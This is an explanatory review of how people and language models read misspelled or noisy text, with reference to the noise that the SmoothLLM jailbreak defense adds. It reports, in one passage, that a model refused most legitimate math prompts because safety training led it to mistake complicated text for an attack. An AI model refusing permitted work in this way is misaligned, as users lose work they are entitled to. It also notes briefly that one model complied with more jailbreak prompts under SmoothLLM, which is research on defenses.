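Both conflict more directly with open-bigram models, in which the reader represents a word as pairs of letters in the right order but not necessarily side by side. "Judge" contains ten such pairs. `Jugde` shares nine of them and `junpe` only three. On this view, readers tolerate transpositions because of how they represent written words, whereas Norris and Kinoshita argue that people perceive words in the same way as other visual objects. Dozens of experiments have not produced a consensus, according to *Do Grading Gray Stimuli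 Help to Encode Letter Position?*

A language model receives an exact sequence of tokens, so its input has none of the uncertainty of human vision. If that uncertainty is why people tolerate transposed letters, a model that copes with them must do so in some other way.

### When the same letters spell another word

According to the noisy-channel account, misplaced letters do little harm as long as only one known word fits them. That isn't true of pairs like "salt" and "slat", "calm" and "clam", or "trial" and "trail". Sally Andrews showed in 1996 that such pairs cause difficulty even when spelled correctly. Adelman and Trifonova note that people identify these words relatively slowly and make more mistakes.

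Rebecca Johnson extended this finding to sentences in 2009. Readers spent longer on words such as "angel", which becomes "angle" when its last two letters are swapped, but only when both words were likely in the context. The delay came late in processing, which could mean that readers had sometimes mistaken one word for the other and had to go back.

Johnson's readers could find the right word by looking again, but rereading does not help when a typo produces another real word that also fits the sentence. For example, transposing two letters can change "The trial starts at nine" to "The trail starts at nine", or "a causal relationship" to "a casual relationship".

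### Other limits on the tolerance

Transpositions may also make a word harder to read when they cross the boundary between two of its meaningful parts. Rayner and colleagues give the example of "sunshine", which is harder to read as `susnhine`, where the swap mixes letters from "sun" and "shine", than as `sunhsine`, where the swap is within "shine". Man and colleagues report that later studies of such boundaries have had mixed results.

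When Mirault and colleagues removed the spaces from half of their French sentences, transpositions slowed reading by 83 milliseconds per word, compared with 67 in the sentences with spaces. Readers of unspaced text have to recognize each word to find out where it ends, so a transposition does more harm. SmoothLLM's noise can overwrite spaces as well as letters.

Skilled adult readers seem to tolerate transposed letters about equally well. Lee and colleagues tested the vocabulary, spelling, reading and memory of 100 participants and found almost no link between the scores and the effect of transposed letters. All the participants were students or staff at one university, however, so the study provides little evidence about weaker readers. Lee and colleagues also cite a study by Kirkby and others in which dyslexic adults showed a smaller difference between transposed and substituted previews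 than other adults did.

The evidence on reading experience is less consistent. Some studies find that children become more tolerant of transpositions as their reading improves, while others find no change with age. By contrast, Man and colleagues describe a study in which transposed letters caused expert Scrabble players less extra trouble in lexical decision than they caused typical university students, perhaps because the game trains people to attend to letter order.

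Man and colleagues tested 54 native Chinese speakers who were highly proficient in English. They read `chepaly` more slowly than "cheaply" but faster than `chegely`, so they showed the same flexibility in a second language whose writing system is very different from that of their first. Their level of English made no clear difference, but the study was too small to rule one out.

### Why Hebrew is different

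Transposed letters disrupt reading in Hebrew far more than in English. *Cambridge University versus Hebrew University* (Velan and Frost, 2007) tested readers who were fluent in both languages. Transpositions impaired their reading of English sentences only slightly but severely impaired their reading of Hebrew ones. Because the same people read both languages, differences in general reading skill cannot easily explain the result.

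Most Hebrew words are built on a root, usually of three consonants, and ordinary Hebrew writing leaves out most of the vowels. Many roots differ only in the order of their consonants. Swapping the last two letters of *krav* ("battle"), for example, produces *kever* ("grave"). A transposition that would leave an obvious misspelling in English can therefore produce a valid word in Hebrew.

Frost concluded that letter processing itself must differ between writing systems. Norris and Kinoshita disagree in *Orthographic processing is universal; It's what you do with it that's different*. They argue that the basic process is the same everywhere and that languages differ in what readers have to do with its results. If so, the noisy-channel account needs no special mechanism for Hebrew. Hebrew readers have to be surer of the order of the letters because a different order so often spells another word.

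## How well do people read text with wrong or missing letters?

Wrong letters slow readers down more than letters in the wrong order, and they usually reduce comprehension too. SmoothLLM never transposes letters, so the fact that people easily read the "Cmabrigde" message is only weak evidence about how well they can read text that SmoothLLM has altered. Experiments with substituted or missing letters are a closer comparison.

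### What wrong letters cost readers

In 1975, Rayner and Kaiser timed people as they read text with substituted letters. Rayner and colleagues summarize the results in their later paper on transpositions. The table shows how much longer people took to read the altered text than normal text. The figures for transpositions are calculated from the reading speeds in the later experiment.

| Place in the word | Transposed letters | Similar-looking wrong letters | Dissimilar wrong letters |
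|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 12% (`probelm`) | 100% (`pncblem`) | 200% (`prkylem`) |
| End | 35% (`problme`) | 100% (`problnc`) | 200% (`problky`) |
| Beginning | 56% (`rpoblem`) | 150% (`qroblem`) | 300% (`fyoblem`) |

The comparison is rough because the transposition experiment altered only about 40 percent of the words. If it had altered every word, and each altered word had added the same amount of time, reading time would have increased by about 31, 87 and 141 percent. Those increases are still smaller than the ones for wrong letters, but only slightly smaller when the wrong letter looks similar to the original and is at the end or beginning of a word. Dissimilar letters clearly slow reading more than transpositions do in every position.

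Comprehension suffered in every condition except the one where similar-looking letters replaced those inside the word. Readers of transposed text, by contrast, answered questions with high accuracy. Rayner and colleagues conclude that people need the specific letters of a word to identify it and cannot rely on context alone. Matt Davis of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit describes a result consistent with this from a 2003 experiment by Pelli, Farell and Moore, in which people saw words obscured by visual noise, like static on a television. Participants did only as well as they could have by recognizing each letter separately.

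Most of the examples from 1975 have two wrong letters out of seven. SmoothLLM's substitution changes at least two characters in only 15 percent of seven-letter words at q = 10 percent, and in 42 percent at q = 20 percent. Its noise at the lower setting is therefore milder than the 1975 examples for most words, but some of its replacements are not letters.

### How predictable is English?

Readers can repair damaged text because English is redundant, meaning that the letters someone has already read limit what can come next. After a "q", for example, a "u" adds almost no information. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) turns this idea into a measurable quantity:

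redundancy = 1 − H / H_max

H is the entropy of the language, the average number of binary digits (bits) per letter that the most efficient code would need. H_max is the entropy if all letters were equally likely and independent, about 4.7 bits per letter for 26 letters. Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English at roughly 2.3 bits per letter when he considered patterns of up to eight letters, which makes the redundancy about 50 percent.

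Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) raised the estimate to about 75 percent by considering longer stretches of text. Shannon asked people to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, counting the space as a letter. After a wrong guess, he told them the correct letter and they moved on. In one passage of 129 characters, the guesser got 89 right.

In another version, people kept guessing until they found each letter. One person needed a single guess for 79 of 102 characters and more than five guesses for only eight. The first guess was right 51% of the time when the guesser knew the four preceding letters, and 80% of the time when the guesser knew the preceding hundred. People could also guess a letter from the text after it almost as well as from the text before it.

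Most mistakes occurred at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways. This may help explain why a wrong first letter disrupted reading so much in Rayner and Kaiser's experiment. Before readers recognize a word, the rest of the word and sentence is less useful for working out its first letter than its later ones.

Shannon's guessers always had correct text to work from, unlike readers of SmoothLLM's noisy copies. At q = 10 percent, the 14 characters before a damaged letter are all intact only 23 percent of the time. Shannon also used ordinary literary English, and he notes that newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry generally led to somewhat poorer scores, so requests with technical terms or unusual names are probably harder to restore than his passages.

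### Can people restore text with half the letters missing?

Shannon proposed testing a text's redundancy by deleting letters and seeing whether people can restore them. If they can restore the text after half its letters are deleted, its redundancy must be more than 50 percent. But a text with that much redundancy can still become unreadable if the deletions remove the letters that distinguish one word from another.

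Eckler (1982), in *Compression of English Text*, discusses a result that Shannon had cited. Six people saw the string `FCTSSTRNGRHNFCTN`, made from "fact is stranger than fiction", and restored an average of 93 percent of the missing text. Eckler objects that people would recognize such a trite phrase more easily than unfamiliar text. He argues that removing half the letters of an ordinary sentence by a fixed rule is likely to cause severe difficulty.

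The example is also easier to read because it keeps nearly all of its consonants. Apart from one "t", only vowels and spaces are missing. Random noise affects letters regardless of how informative they are. In "What is a good name for a small grey cat?", it is as likely to hit the "c" in "cat" as the "a", and `_at` fits more words than `c_t`.

### Why a gap is easier to repair than a wrong letter

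A reader who sees `pro_lem` knows where the missing letter belongs and can trust the other six, but one who sees `prohlem` first has to work out which letter is wrong. A seven-letter word with one marked gap has 26 possible originals, compared with 7 × 25 = 175 when one letter is wrong and unmarked. For two letters, the numbers rise to 676 and 13,125.

Most of these candidates aren't words, so a reader has far fewer to choose from. Still, a reader can't mistake a marked gap for correct text, but might miss a wrong letter that forms another word, such as "game" for "name".

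We can express the difference using entropy, the uncertainty that remains about each letter after a reader sees the damaged text. The calculation below assumes that the text is lower-case, every letter is equally likely, and context gives no help.

| Damage to 10 percent of the letters | Average uncertainty left per letter |
|---|---|
| Marked gaps | 0.47 bits |
| Random replacements from SmoothLLM's 100 characters | 0.63 bits |
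| Wrong lower-case letters | 0.93 bits |

Unmarked wrong letters leave twice as much uncertainty as gaps. SmoothLLM's substitutions fall between the two because 74 of its 100 possible replacement characters usually stand out inside a lower-case word, so its noise is easier to repair than an equal number of random lower-case letters. The visible characters can still distract readers. Davis cites a 1997 study that found that "CaSe MiXiNg" slows reading substantially, and about a quarter of SmoothLLM's replacements are capitals.

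After an insertion, the reader only has to discard the extra character, which is easy in `c,at` or `ca7t`. It is harder when the extra character is a lower-case letter that fits, as when an inserted "o" turns "the small grey cat" into "the small grey coat".

### Digits and symbols that look like letters

Some substitutions hardly obscure a word because the new character resembles the old one. *Breaking the boundaries* describes a masked priming experiment in which people responded faster to "MATERIAL" after a brief glimpse of `M4T3R14L` than after a comparison prime. The digits replace half the word's letters. The paper proposes that readers are briefly uncertain about each letter's identity, much as they are about its position, so a "4" can pass for an "A".

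Other priming results suggest that shape matters little. According to *Visual similarity effects on masked priming*, Bowers, Vigliocco and Haan found that "kiss" helped people recognize "KISS" about as much as "edge" helped them recognize "EDGE", although the letters of "kiss" look much the same in upper and lower case and those of "edge" do not. They took this as evidence that readers convert shapes into abstract letters, which are the same in either case. Both findings could be correct. Readers have learned that "e" and "E" are the same letter, whereas a "3" can stand for an "E" only because of its shape.

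These experiments measure how quickly people respond to single words, not whether they understand a text. They also use characters chosen to look like the letters they replace, whereas SmoothLLM chooses replacements at random. It might replace an "o" with a zero, a capital "O" or a "c", but most of the 100 possible characters look nothing like an "o". Rayner and Kaiser's results for dissimilar letters, which tripled or quadrupled reading time, are therefore a better guide to the effect of random substitution than results for words like `M4T3R14L`.

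Letters that look like digits can mislead readers of numbers. In `1S grams`, the "S" is easy to take for the 5 it replaced, so readers still get the right amount. But if the noise inserts a capital "O" after 15, `15O grams` looks like 150 grams.

### When readers correct the sentence itself

Readers also repair whole sentences, and sometimes they replace what the writer actually meant. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, extend the noisy-channel idea from words to sentences. Ryskin, Futrell and colleagues, in *Comprehenders Model the Nature of Noise in the Environment*, write the rule as:

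P(sᵢ | sₚ) ∝ P(sᵢ) × P(sᵢ → sₚ)

Here sₚ is the sentence the reader perceives, and sᵢ is a sentence the writer may have intended. P(sᵢ) is the probability that someone would want to write sᵢ, and P(sᵢ → sₚ) is the probability that errors would turn sᵢ into sₚ.

"The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that the candle receives the daughter. If the writer left out "to", the daughter receives the candle. Suppose people mean the sensible version 1,000 times as often as the strange one, and a writer drops the "to" once in 500 sentences. The sensible reading then has a relative weight of 1,000 × 1/500 = 2, against about 1 for the literal reading, so a rational reader gives the sensible reading a probability of about 67 percent.

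Real readers are similarly divided. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (Bader and Meng, 2025) reports that participants in the 2013 study gave the literally correct answer only about half the time for sentences of this kind. They were correct about 60 percent of the time for sentences such as "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", which make sense only if the reader assumes the "to" was added by mistake. Accuracy on the sensible versions was nearly 100 percent.

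The difference between a missing and an extra word fits the theory. A writer can drop a particular word in only one way but can insert any of thousands, so any specific insertion is less likely. Readers are even less likely to make larger repairs. They rarely reinterpreted "The ball kicked the girl", which would require adding two words ("was" and "by") or swapping the nouns.

Gibson and colleagues also found that people depart from the literal meaning more often when the surrounding text contains more errors, and less often when strange sentences are common. The worked example follows the same pattern. The probability of the sensible reading rises to 91 percent if the reader comes to think that writers drop "to" once in 100 sentences, and falls to about 17 percent if strange meanings become ten times as common instead.

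Readers also learn what kind of errors to expect. Ryskin and colleagues asked 293 people, and then another 880, to retype 95 sentences and correct any that seemed wrong. Some participants saw sentences with missing words ("in the nick time"), while others saw extra or exchanged words. In the larger experiment, people who had seen missing words were more likely to repair an ambiguous sentence by adding a word than people who had seen a mixture of errors. Those who had seen exchanged words made more exchanges. The effect for extra words was not statistically significant.

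Someone who read several noisy copies from SmoothLLM might likewise learn to ignore stray symbols while still trusting the word order. For that reason, the percentages from these experiments may not apply directly to SmoothLLM. The experiments also used a different kind of noise, with missing, extra or swapped words in otherwise clean text.

In German, changing two letters can turn an absurd sentence into a sensible one. `Den Dackel hat der Knochen gegessen` means that the bone has eaten the dachshund. Changing "Den" to "Der" and "der" to "den" makes it mean that the dachshund has eaten the bone. Bader and Meng treat this as an exchange of two words, and found that people often answered questions about the absurd sentence as if they had read the sensible one. People seldom did so for `Der Knochen hat den Dackel gegessen`, which has the same absurd meaning in the usual word order. Exchanging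 the articles there would put the object first, a pattern about seven times rarer in a collection of German texts.

Researchers disagree about what such answers reveal. They may reflect a rational inference, or a quick and shallow reading that misses the grammar. People may also understand the sentence correctly and make a mistake only when answering the question. The task affects the results. When Bader and Meng explicitly asked participants to correct implausible sentences, participants often swapped nouns, a repair they had hardly seemed to consider when answering questions. The corrections in Ryskin and colleagues' study may therefore overstate how often people reinterpret a sentence in ordinary reading.

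If the inference account is right, noise can change how people interpret even the correctly spelled words in a text. In clean text, "How do I make a chert tool?" is an unusual but clear question about making a stone tool. When the words around it are misspelled, "chert" looks like another misspelling, and a reader may well conclude that the writer wants a tool for making charts.

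## How much accuracy do language models lose on misspelled input?

Recent large models lose only a few points of accuracy to ordinary typing errors, but far more when the answer depends on exact wording or on a single number. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, added typing errors to standard test questions and compared four models' scores with and without them. The tests included GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as a request for an answer without commas.

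| Model | GSM8K, clean | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos | IFEval, clean | 70% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 91.0% | 78.4% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5% | 94.1% | 92.2% | 88.9% | 74.7% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.2% | 85.1% | 79.0% | 68.1% | 56.7% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 74.2% | 69.2% | 58.1% | 56.0% | 37.7% |

The typo rate here is the number of errors per hundred words, whereas SmoothLLM's q is the percentage of characters changed. An English word and the space after it take up about six characters, so q = 10 percent makes about 60 changes per hundred words. That is as many as in the heavier conditions in the table, and Liu and colleagues call the 70 percent rate a severe stress test.

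### How MulTypo imitates typing errors

The errors came from MulTypo, a program by Zhao and colleagues that imitates a person typing on a physical keyboard. It works as follows:

1. It multiplies the typo rate by the number of words. At 10 percent, a 50-word question gets five errors.
2. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to get an error as a four-letter one. It skips one-letter words and numbers. Once a word has an error, its weight halves, which spreads the errors over the text.
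3. It picks a position in the word. The first letter never changes, and the weights rise evenly from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last. In "problem", the second letter has an 11 percent chance and the last letter 22 percent.
4. It picks an operation. Replacement, deletion and transposition each have a probability of 28.25 percent, and insertion has 15.25 percent. Replacements and insertions use the key directly to the left or right. Transpositions need two letters that different hands type, so "water", which the left hand types alone, never becomes `wtaer`.
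5. It checks that the text has really changed, and repeats the process until it has made enough errors.

At least 15 people per language judged whether the results looked natural. In English, they accepted an average of 10 out of 15 sentences from MulTypo, and 4.8 out of 15 from a program that makes the same four kinds of edit but ignores the keyboard. MulTypo did significantly better in all 12 languages except Arabic.

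Zhao and colleagues then tested three families of open models, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, answered two kinds of multiple-choice question, solved arithmetic problems and translated text. The errors affected only the material of each task, whereas SmoothLLM's noise also affects the instructions.

### Which tasks tolerate a lost word?

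A model can often classify a text correctly without one of its words, because the remaining words indicate the same answer. In the sentence-comparison task, the Qwen3 models' scores barely changed at a typo rate of 10 percent. Their arithmetic accuracy fell from about 40 percent on clean text to about 27 percent at the highest typo rate. Zhao and colleagues limited each arithmetic solution to 200 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short.

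Guessing makes classification look more robust than it is. The sentence-comparison task has three possible answers, so a model that guesses gets about a third of them right, whereas guessing on arithmetic problems almost never gives the right answer. In a separate run with Gemma 3 4B, sentence-comparison accuracy fell from 55.8 percent at the lowest typo rate to 43.2 percent at the highest, which removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing.

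The same effect may explain a puzzling result in *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026), which tested 12 small and medium-sized models on multiple-choice questions with errors in up to half the words. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell as the noise increased, but accuracy on a much harder science test showed no clear pattern. Kodavali and Singh suggest that the difficulty of the questions outweighs the effect of the typos. Models that already score close to chance also have little accuracy to lose.

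The loss on open-ended requests varies widely between benchmarks. At the 70 percent typo rate, GPT-5.2's score fell by 25.5 points on IFEval but by less than one point on AlpacaFarm, where a second model compares each reply with a fixed reference reply. Most general requests allow many good answers, while IFEval accepts a reply only if it meets every condition. A model can therefore fail by copying a misspelling of a word that the reply must contain. The AlpacaFarm result is less certain, because the judging model's choices matched people's in only 72 percent of the comparisons that Liu and colleagues checked.

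Typos also affect code generation, although the evidence for lost accuracy is less direct. *Code Roulette* (2025) compared the programs that models wrote from clean and misspelled requests. Similarity dropped quickly as typos increased, ending near 0.3 on a scale where 1 means identical, by which point the requests were essentially unreadable. Replacing words with synonyms had less effect. Two different programs can both be correct, so lower similarity shows that the output changed but doesn't show how often it failed.

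*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) tested models by running the code they generated. It counts a problem as solved only if the model passes with all five altered versions of the description. By this rule, the share of Java problems solved fell from 65 to 45 percent for Magicoder 7B and from 57 to 29 percent for QwenCode. These figures cover altered descriptions in general, not only those with typos.

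### Why do estimates for arithmetic differ so much?

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses at a low noise level. They introduced one typo into each of 10 percent of the words, either replacing a character with one from a neighboring key or swapping two letters. The table compares results on arithmetic with those on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

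| Model | GSM8K, clean | Wrong letters | Transposed letters | BoolQ, clean | Wrong letters | Transposed letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 97% | 93% | 82% | 88% | 77% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 96% | 87% | 73% | 89% | 70% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 87.8% | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 87.5% | 80.9% | 82.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 83.4% | 72.3% | 75.2% |
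| Mistral 7B | 39.7% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 84.7% | 73.1% | 75.8% |

Llama 3.1 8B lost 18 points of accuracy on text with wrong letters and 28 on text with transposed letters. In tests by Liu and colleagues at the same nominal noise rate, its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, lost only 2.7 points.

Part of the difference arises because this noise affects numbers, which MulTypo leaves unchanged. Zhu and colleagues examined 237 cases in which a model had solved the clean problem. When a transposition affected a number, 77 percent of the answers became wrong, compared with 33 percent when it did not.

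In many of these failures, the model reads the input correctly, but the typo has changed the problem. If "16 eggs" becomes "61 eggs", a model that correctly solves the new problem will give an answer that doesn't match the answer key.

The rest of the gap is harder to explain, and the study's own results are inconsistent. In a separate run on 500 arithmetic problems, transpositions at the same rate lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy only from 69.4 to 68.2 percent. Zhu and colleagues do not explain why the loss in their main experiment was so much larger, at 28 points. With errors in 30 percent of words, the highest rate they tested, Mistral 7B got only 45 percent right on a task with two options, which is worse than guessing. Some of its replies were probably not usable answers. Until someone reproduces the larger losses, they are better evidence that typos can seriously reduce accuracy than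 of the size of the usual loss.

When its input contained wrong letters, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 14.7 points of accuracy across four tasks if it reasoned before answering, and 9.3 if it did not. The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the loss, but it tested GPT-5.4 on only 100 questions per task, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

The study gives more convincing evidence that the effect of errors depends on where they occur. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues used arithmetic problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Transpositions in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21 points, while transpositions in an equally long irrelevant part lowered it by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

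Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, searched for the most harmful typos instead of choosing them at random. Four such typos reduced the accuracy of an earlier version of Mistral 7B on GSM8K from 43.7 to 27.1 percent, while four random ones reduced it only to 39.2 percent. Gemma 7B's accuracy fell from 39.9 to 29.8 percent with chosen typos and did not fall with random ones. In one problem, "year" became `yar` and "has" became `haas`, and the model reversed the relation between the number of novels someone wrote this year and last year. Most random typos do not cause such errors, but some will.

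### Do larger models cope better?

Larger models usually lose less accuracy on misspelled input. At a 10 percent typo rate, the smallest Gemma 3 model lost 9.9 percent of its score on clean input, and the largest lost 3.7 percent. The smallest OLMo 2 model lost 9.5 percent, and the largest lost 4.3 percent. But the smallest and largest Qwen3 models both lost 5.7 percent, and the middle one lost 8.2 percent.

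High accuracy on clean text does not guarantee robustness to typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 models could identify what a user wants from a short command. Qwen2 7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8 percent, but lost nearly nine times as many points to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5 7B. The 28 models that did reasonably well on clean commands lost no measurable accuracy when everything was in lower case, and they lost an average of 2.2 points when neighboring words were swapped.

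Training may matter as much as size. Microsoft's Phi-4 was one of the largest models Kodavali and Singh tested, but it lost the most accuracy on a set of reasoning puzzles, dropping 9.8 percent when the input had typing errors. They suspect that the Phi models were trained on too little messy text, because Microsoft used largely synthetic data. Phi-4 is also the model that complied with more jailbreak prompts with SmoothLLM than without it in tests by Pratap and colleagues. Unfamiliarity with damaged text could explain both results, but neither study tested this.

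Training a model to follow instructions raises its scores without making it less sensitive to typos. Zhao and colleagues report that the arithmetic accuracy of the instruction-tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 percent at a 40 percent typo rate. Giving models up to five worked examples in the prompt did not narrow the accuracy gap between clean and misspelled text.

### Are some languages more sensitive?

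Typos tend to do more harm in languages with less training data or a non-Latin script. At a 10 percent typo rate, the Qwen3 models lost 17.5 percent of their score in Bengali and 10 percent in Hindi, but only 3.3 percent in French. The Gemma models lost 11.9 percent in Russian and nothing in English. Models also translated misspelled English into other languages more reliably than other misspelled languages into English.

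The ranking of languages by robustness is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues describe English as consistently the most robust, but the Qwen3 models lost more in English (5.6 percent) than in French, German, Russian or Arabic. The averages also cover different tasks for different languages. The Greek tests included no arithmetic, and the Bengali tests left out the sentence-comparison task, which misspellings affect less, so part of the difference between these languages comes from the choice of tasks.

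In Chinese, one character often carries as much meaning as an English word. When Zhu and colleagues replaced Chinese characters with others that have nearby Unicode codes, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on elementary arithmetic fell from 94 to 64 percent. Swapping neighboring characters lowered it to 81 percent. People rarely make the first kind of error, since they usually type Chinese by pronunciation, but a defense that substitutes random characters could do similar damage.

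Typos can also add to other difficulties in a request. Liu and colleagues used a program to rewrite GSM8K problems with the kind of grammar that learners of English might use. This alone lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 9 to 25 points, depending on which first language the program imitated. Adding typos lowered accuracy further, by about as much on average across the four models as in standard English. However, human raters found that many rewritten prompts had lost some of their content, so not all of the drop from the grammar changes reflects difficulty with the grammar itself.

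### Human errors and random edits

Models cope better with typos that people might make than with random edits. Zhao and colleagues compared MulTypo with errors from Wikipedia's edit history and with their naive program. These are Gemma 3 4B's arithmetic scores:

| Typo rate | MulTypo | Wikipedia errors | Naive edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 46.9% |
| 40% | 42.7% | 36.2% | 26.0% |
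| 70% | 38.8% | 16.4% | 12.0% |

The likely reason is that models have seen many human typos in their training data. However, Zhao and colleagues do not state whether the naive program also leaves numbers unchanged. If it doesn't, altered quantities could explain much of the difference. A similar test with Qwen3 4B on the sentence-comparison task found no significant difference between MulTypo and random edits.

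The paper places MulTypo's effect between the other two methods, but its results show that MulTypo did the least harm in 12 of 15 combinations of task and typo rate. MulTypo may therefore do less harm than real errors, although the Wikipedia collection also contains some edits that replace a word with one that means something different. SmoothLLM's noise is more like the naive edits, with the added difficulty of symbols and capitals, so scores based on MulTypo probably underestimate how much accuracy models lose to SmoothLLM's noise.

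### How do models compare with people?

Earlier language systems handled misspellings much worse than people do. In 2018, Belinkov and Bisk showed that both artificial scrambling and natural typos broke neural translation systems. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) describes one of their remedies, which was to represent each word by the average of its characters so that letter order made no difference. GPT-4 could read scrambled text without such a design. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), Cao, Kojima and colleagues scrambled all the letters of every word in recent news sentences, including the first and last, and GPT-4's reconstructions removed 95 percent of the edit distance to the originals. When GPT-4 answered questions about scrambled text, its accuracy gain over text with random letters was 87.8 percent as large as the gain with clean text. On a set of algebra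 problems with the numerals left intact, scrambling lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9 to 64.2 percent and GPT-3.5's from 52.8 to 29.9 percent.

Few people could read such text easily, but Cao and colleagues did not test human readers. Liu and colleagues come closer to comparing people with models directly, because members of their team checked 45 prompts at each typo rate against the clean originals. They judged that 88.3 percent of the prompts kept both their meaning and key information at the lowest rate, 76.7 percent at the middle rate and 63.3 percent at the highest. Yet at the highest rate GPT-5.2 kept 94 percent of its clean GSM8K score, which suggests that it recovered some text that people considered seriously damaged.

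The two figures measure different things. The raters looked at prompts from six tests, not just arithmetic. They also had the originals in front of them and did not have to solve the problems. On IFEval, GPT-5.2 kept only 67 percent of its score on clean input, close to the raters' figure.

In Zhu and colleagues' BoolQ results, every model is more accurate with transposed letters than with wrong ones, as people are, but in arithmetic every model does worse with transpositions. This may be because swapping two digits in a number leaves another plausible number.

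### What an average score can hide

Average accuracy shows only the net change in correct answers. When Zhu and colleagues transposed letters in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the accuracy of GPT-5.4 without reasoning rose from 83 to 86 percent. Some answers must have changed from wrong to right, and others may have changed from right to wrong. Multiple-choice tests can also hide misreadings. If the options are not misspelled, as in the tests by Liu and colleagues, a model that misreads the question may still recognize the only sensible answer.

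A lower score can also reflect refusals rather than misreading. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rearranged the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, a different and more drastic change than adding typos. On average, accuracy fell by 3 percent for GPT-5.4, 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52 percent for Claude 4.6 Opus. Claude's accuracy fell largely because it refused to work on most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. The paper attributes the refusals to safety training that leads the model to mistake complicated text for an attack.

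A highly accurate model can also still change the meaning of many sentences. Sperduti and Moreo found that only 0.12 percent of the distinct words in the British National Corpus become indistinguishable from another word when readers ignore the order of the inner letters, as "form" and "from" do. They then removed these words from 2.55 million sentences and had BERT, a language model from 2018, choose between the candidates from context. BERT chose correctly 96.6 percent of the time, but it still chose the wrong word in about 87,000 sentences, even though the rest of each sentence was clean.

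The most serious gap in MulTypo's tests is corrupted numbers. If a problem contains three two-digit numbers, SmoothLLM's substitutions at q = 10 percent turn at least one of them into a different valid number in about one copy in 20. A model with a perfect score on MulTypo's tests could still solve the wrong problem in all of those copies.

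## How do language models recover the meaning of a corrupted word?

When a typing error breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, language models usually recover the word by combining those tokens, in their early and middle layers, into an internal representation close to that of the correctly spelled word. This works well when the tokens contain the right letters in the right order, and less well when some letters are wrong. When the text is very noisy, some models also write out a cleaned version before they answer.

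### What one wrong letter does to the input

A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives the language model only the identity of each token, not its letters. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token. An extra "e" turns it into `youneg`, which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". A person sees one stray letter, but the model receives a pronoun and what looks like the start of "negative" instead of the token for "young".

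How much a typo changes a model's input depends on the tokenizer. According to *TokSuite* (2025), tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to noise, because a single wrong character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Tokenizers with smaller units split the correct and misspelled versions of a word more similarly.

### How the pieces become a word

A model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector in a series of layers. In each layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately.

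In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that are normally one token in Llama 2 7B, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked which entry in the model's vocabulary was closest to the vector of the last piece. Around the middle of the model, the closest entry was the original word more than 80 percent of the time.

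They then repeated the test with misspelled words, made by swapping two neighboring letters or by deleting or inserting one. The model matched only about 40 percent of these to the original word. Wrong letters therefore add considerable difficulty beyond that caused by unfamiliar tokens. A failed match does not prove that the meaning was lost, since the vector may represent it in another way.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out how the pieces combine. They measured success by the cosine similarity of two vectors near the end of the model:

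similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the vector of the last piece of a split word and v is the vector of the same word as a single token. A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction. In Llama 2 7B, "poor" split into "po" and "or" scored 0.91, while "error" split into "err" and "or" scored 0.48, although both are spelled correctly. Among the fifth of split words with the highest scores, the model's top prediction for the next token was the same as for the intact word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in the lowest fifth.

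For a two-piece word, most of the work happens very early and has two stages:

1. Attention passes a weak signal about the first piece ("po") to the last piece ("or").
2. The feed-forward network combines this signal with the last piece to form something close to "poor".

Busigin and Pinter tested this by copying internal values from one run of the model into another. When they copied the attention output for "po" + "or" into the run for "err" + "or", the result came to resemble "poor". Across 6,409 pairs of words with the same last piece, copying the attention output closed 53 percent of the gap between a failed and a successful reconstruction. In pairs with the same first piece, copying the attention output made almost no difference, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53 percent of the gap. They found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested.

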